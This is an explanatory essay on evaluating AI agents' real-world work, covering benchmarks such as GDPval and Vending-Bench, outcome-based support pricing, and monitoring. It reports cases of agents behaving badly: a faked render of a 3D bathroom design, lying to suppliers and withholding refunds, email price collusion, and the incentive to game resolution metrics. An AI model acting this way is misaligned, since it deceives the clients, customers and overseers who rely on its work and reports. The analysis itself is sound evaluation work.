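|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed everything that people accepted, it must also have passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable work and 11% of Opus 4.8's. For the earlier models, the corresponding figure was at most about 3%. So the judge's false passes became more common as the agents improved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture looked good, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help a developer compare versions.

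The evaluators only play the part of the client. Nobody checked whether an advertisement brought in any business. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index therefore measures the quality of outputs, much as project maintainers' reviews of coding patches do.

### Blind preference in GDPval

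In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ask experts which piece of work they prefer. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, and its public part has 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding is imperfect because models have recognizable styles, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

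Experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. Having several experts judge each comparison reduces the effect of individual tastes, but not of shared ones. The highest-scoring model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons and did particularly well on formatting and layout. GPT-5 scored lower but was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who needs correct figures more than attractive slides might therefore rank GPT-5 higher.

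Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a set of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, with about 3% of all the losses being catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they preferred the model's work after all. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. A poor deliverable can also win because the professional's was poor too.

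OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the share of wins and ties had risen to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' more recent *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it rates models against one another and doesn't show how often their work matches a professional's.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of one benchmark and 6.3% of the other. Both measure whether the work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. The freelance projects include much more 3D design, video and audio. They also take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on them did not fall as that time rose.

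GDPval's prompts also contain everything needed for the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on either benchmark would not show that agents can take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

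Human acceptance is also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a task when an expert lets a model try once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)·*H*

In this formula, *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the share of results that are good enough. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as an expert, but with *w* = 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which had *w* = 12.5%, the process was slower than the expert working alone. Ignoring the model's time, the process saves time only if *w* is above 109/404, or about 27%. With *w* = 84.9%, it would be about 2.4 times as fast, and most of the time it took would be spent on review. The formula assumes that the reviewer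 notices every bad result, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic one that gets through.

### When the score is money

Some tests measure how well a business does instead of judging individual pieces of work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run over a long period. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent emails to imaginary executives and declared the business closed. The simulation had no option to close the business, so it kept charging fees, and the agent protested against "unauthorized fees after business termination". Its emails went out as intended, so a check on each action would have found nothing wrong with them.

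The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. A score like this reflects the combined effect of thousands of decisions, including ones no test author thought to check.

Judging an agent by its balance can also reward misconduct. If an agent owes a customer $3 and doesn't pay, its balance is $3 higher. In a version of the test where agents compete with one another, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and withheld refunds, according to the test's developer, Andon Labs, quoted in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT and Codex*. GPT-5.5 used honest tactics and still won, so cheating wasn't necessary, but no one could tell from the balances alone which agent had cheated.

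*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a later competition in which three agents began to coordinate their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The shop would have the same problem if it scored its refund agent by money saved, because an agent that refused every refund would score highest.

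A profit is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents that manage a network of machines in which every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. An owner who saw only a profit might credit the agent for a result that the simple program would have beaten.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but lost money overall. Its mistakes added up, and customers learned to talk it into discounts. Each discount was a valid price change, so reading the price back would have confirmed it. The second phase went better, but a newer model, new instructions, and more tools and agent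 roles were all introduced together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The agents choose the products, prices and suppliers, while people do the physical work for a fee. Real customers make these trials more realistic than a simulation, but staff at AI companies may be unusually keen to test an agent's limits.

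### When a support company calls a conversation resolved

Some companies that sell support agents charge for each problem solved, so their contracts have to define success. Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, part of Intercom's documentation, either the customer confirms the resolution or Intercom assumes it because the customer doesn't reply.

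| What happens | How Intercom counts it |
|---|---|
| the customer replies "That helped" | confirmed resolution, charged |
| Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more help | assumed resolution, charged |
| the answer frustrates the customer, who leaves without saying so | assumed resolution, charged |
| after an answer, the customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect details first, and the customer gives up | resolution, charged |
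| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | abandoned, no charge |
| the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge |

Fin hands a conversation to a person without charge if it detects frustration, which should prevent some of the wrong charges. The refund when a customer returns also helps, but the rule as written applies only if they return to the same conversation. A customer who starts a new conversation, phones the shop or disputes the payment with the bank would still count as satisfied.

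Intercom's wider term "outcome" also includes outputs. *Understanding Fin Outcomes* states that an outcome occurs when Fin completes the action the business configured. This action can be a handoff to a human, when the customer's problem is still unsolved. Marketing descriptions can be looser than the contract. For example, Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* states that businesses pay only when a customer confirms that the answer helped, which conflicts with Intercom's documentation.

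Other vendors use different rules for counting a success. According to My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a blog post by a competitor, Zendesk waits for 72 hours without a message, while Sierra counts outcomes that the customer has confirmed. A rule that accepts silence also counts customers who gave up as successes. Requiring confirmation misses real successes, because many customers who ask about delivery times get their answer and have no reason to write back.

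Apparently no one has published a measurement of how often customers who go silent still have their problem, and this could change the resolution rate a great deal. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 100 end with a confirmation, 600 with silence and 300 with a handoff to staff. The vendor counts the first two groups as resolved and reports a rate of 70%. If 10% of the silent customers still had their problem, the true rate is 64%, and if 40% did, it is 46%. Checking a random sample of 200 silent conversations for missing refunds and for contact through other channels would give the share of failures to within about seven percentage points.

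The definition also affects what an agent learns. Intercom charges $0.99 if the customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if the silence follows a question. An agent trained to maximize these charges would do better by guessing which order the customer meant than by asking. No evidence suggests that Intercom trains Fin this way, but a shop that rewards its own agent for resolutions would probably create the same incentive.

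### Finding out what the agent contributed

Later results have other drawbacks. A benchmark can simulate the settlement of a payment, but a real shop may wait weeks to learn that a bank has returned a refund. By then the shop may have replaced the agent with a new version. Results also depend on things other than the agent. Complaints may fall because the shop found a better lamp supplier, or rise because of the holidays, so comparing the months before and after the agent's launch can mislead.

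Comparing the agent with staff in the same month doesn't solve the problem if the agent gets the easier cases. Suppose half of 2,000 complaints are simple and half are difficult. The agent would solve 94% of the simple ones and 50% of the difficult ones, and staff would solve 90% and 46%, so the agent is four percentage points better on both kinds. The table shows how many complaints each side solves under two ways of dividing the work.

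| How the shop divides the complaints | Agent solves | Staff solve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent gets 800 simple and 200 difficult, staff get the rest | 852 of 1,000 | 548 of 1,000 | 30 points |
| random division, with about 500 of each kind per group | 720 of 1,000 | 680 of 1,000 | 4 points |

Random division makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways the shop hasn't thought of, so the difference between their results estimates the agent's contribution. That is about 40 extra solved complaints per 1,000, not all 720. Chance can still make the groups differ, and with 1,000 complaints in each, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the shop could not be sure that the agent was better. With 5,000 in each, the margin would be just under two points.

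The shop has to count every complaint in the group it was first assigned to. If it leaves out conversations the agent handed to staff, the agent's group loses its hardest cases and the bias returns. It should also keep each customer in one group, so that a second complaint counts against whoever handled the first.

Randomization can't fix a bad measure of success. If the agent makes it harder to reach a person, more of its customers will fall silent, and a measure that counts silence as success will show an improvement. Both groups therefore need the same independent check, such as whether the right refund or replacement arrived and whether the customer contacted the shop again within 30 days. The comparison group should be served by staff if the shop is deciding whether to replace them with the agent, or by a simple web form if it is deciding between the agent and a form.

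### What operators could track

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, draw on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. They map the field and its open problems, and do not prescribe a set of measurements. For the refund agent, the categories could translate into the following:

| Category | NIST's question, in short | What the shop could track |
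|---|---|---|
| functionality | does it still work as intended? | share of sampled refunds that are correct |
| operational | is the service consistent? | timeouts, duplicate calls, cost per complaint |
| human factors | is it transparent and of high quality for people? | repeat contacts, false statements to customers |
| security | can people attack or misuse it? | attempts to talk the agent into improper refunds |
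| compliance | does it follow laws and other rules? | refunds above $50 without prior approval |
| large-scale impacts | does it promote human flourishing? | whether some groups of customers get worse results |

Several of the problems in the report concern later results. The correct verdict on a system's work is often late, expensive to get or unavailable, and some effects show up only when an operator tracks them for a long time. Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it. They were also concerned about the streetlight effect, in which people study whatever data are easiest to get, such as the number of closed tickets rather than the number of customers who gave up.

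Asking customers can be unreliable. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy, so a low score may exaggerate the problem while many people who gave up never answer. The shop could instead phone a random sample of customers and record how many it fails to reach.

Participants also asked for performance baselines and for a review whenever results depart from them by more than a set threshold. To measure a baseline, the shop has to start before the agent takes over, recording how many complaints handled by staff lead to a second message within 30 days. If it later keeps a small random share of complaints with staff, it can update the baseline as products and customers change.
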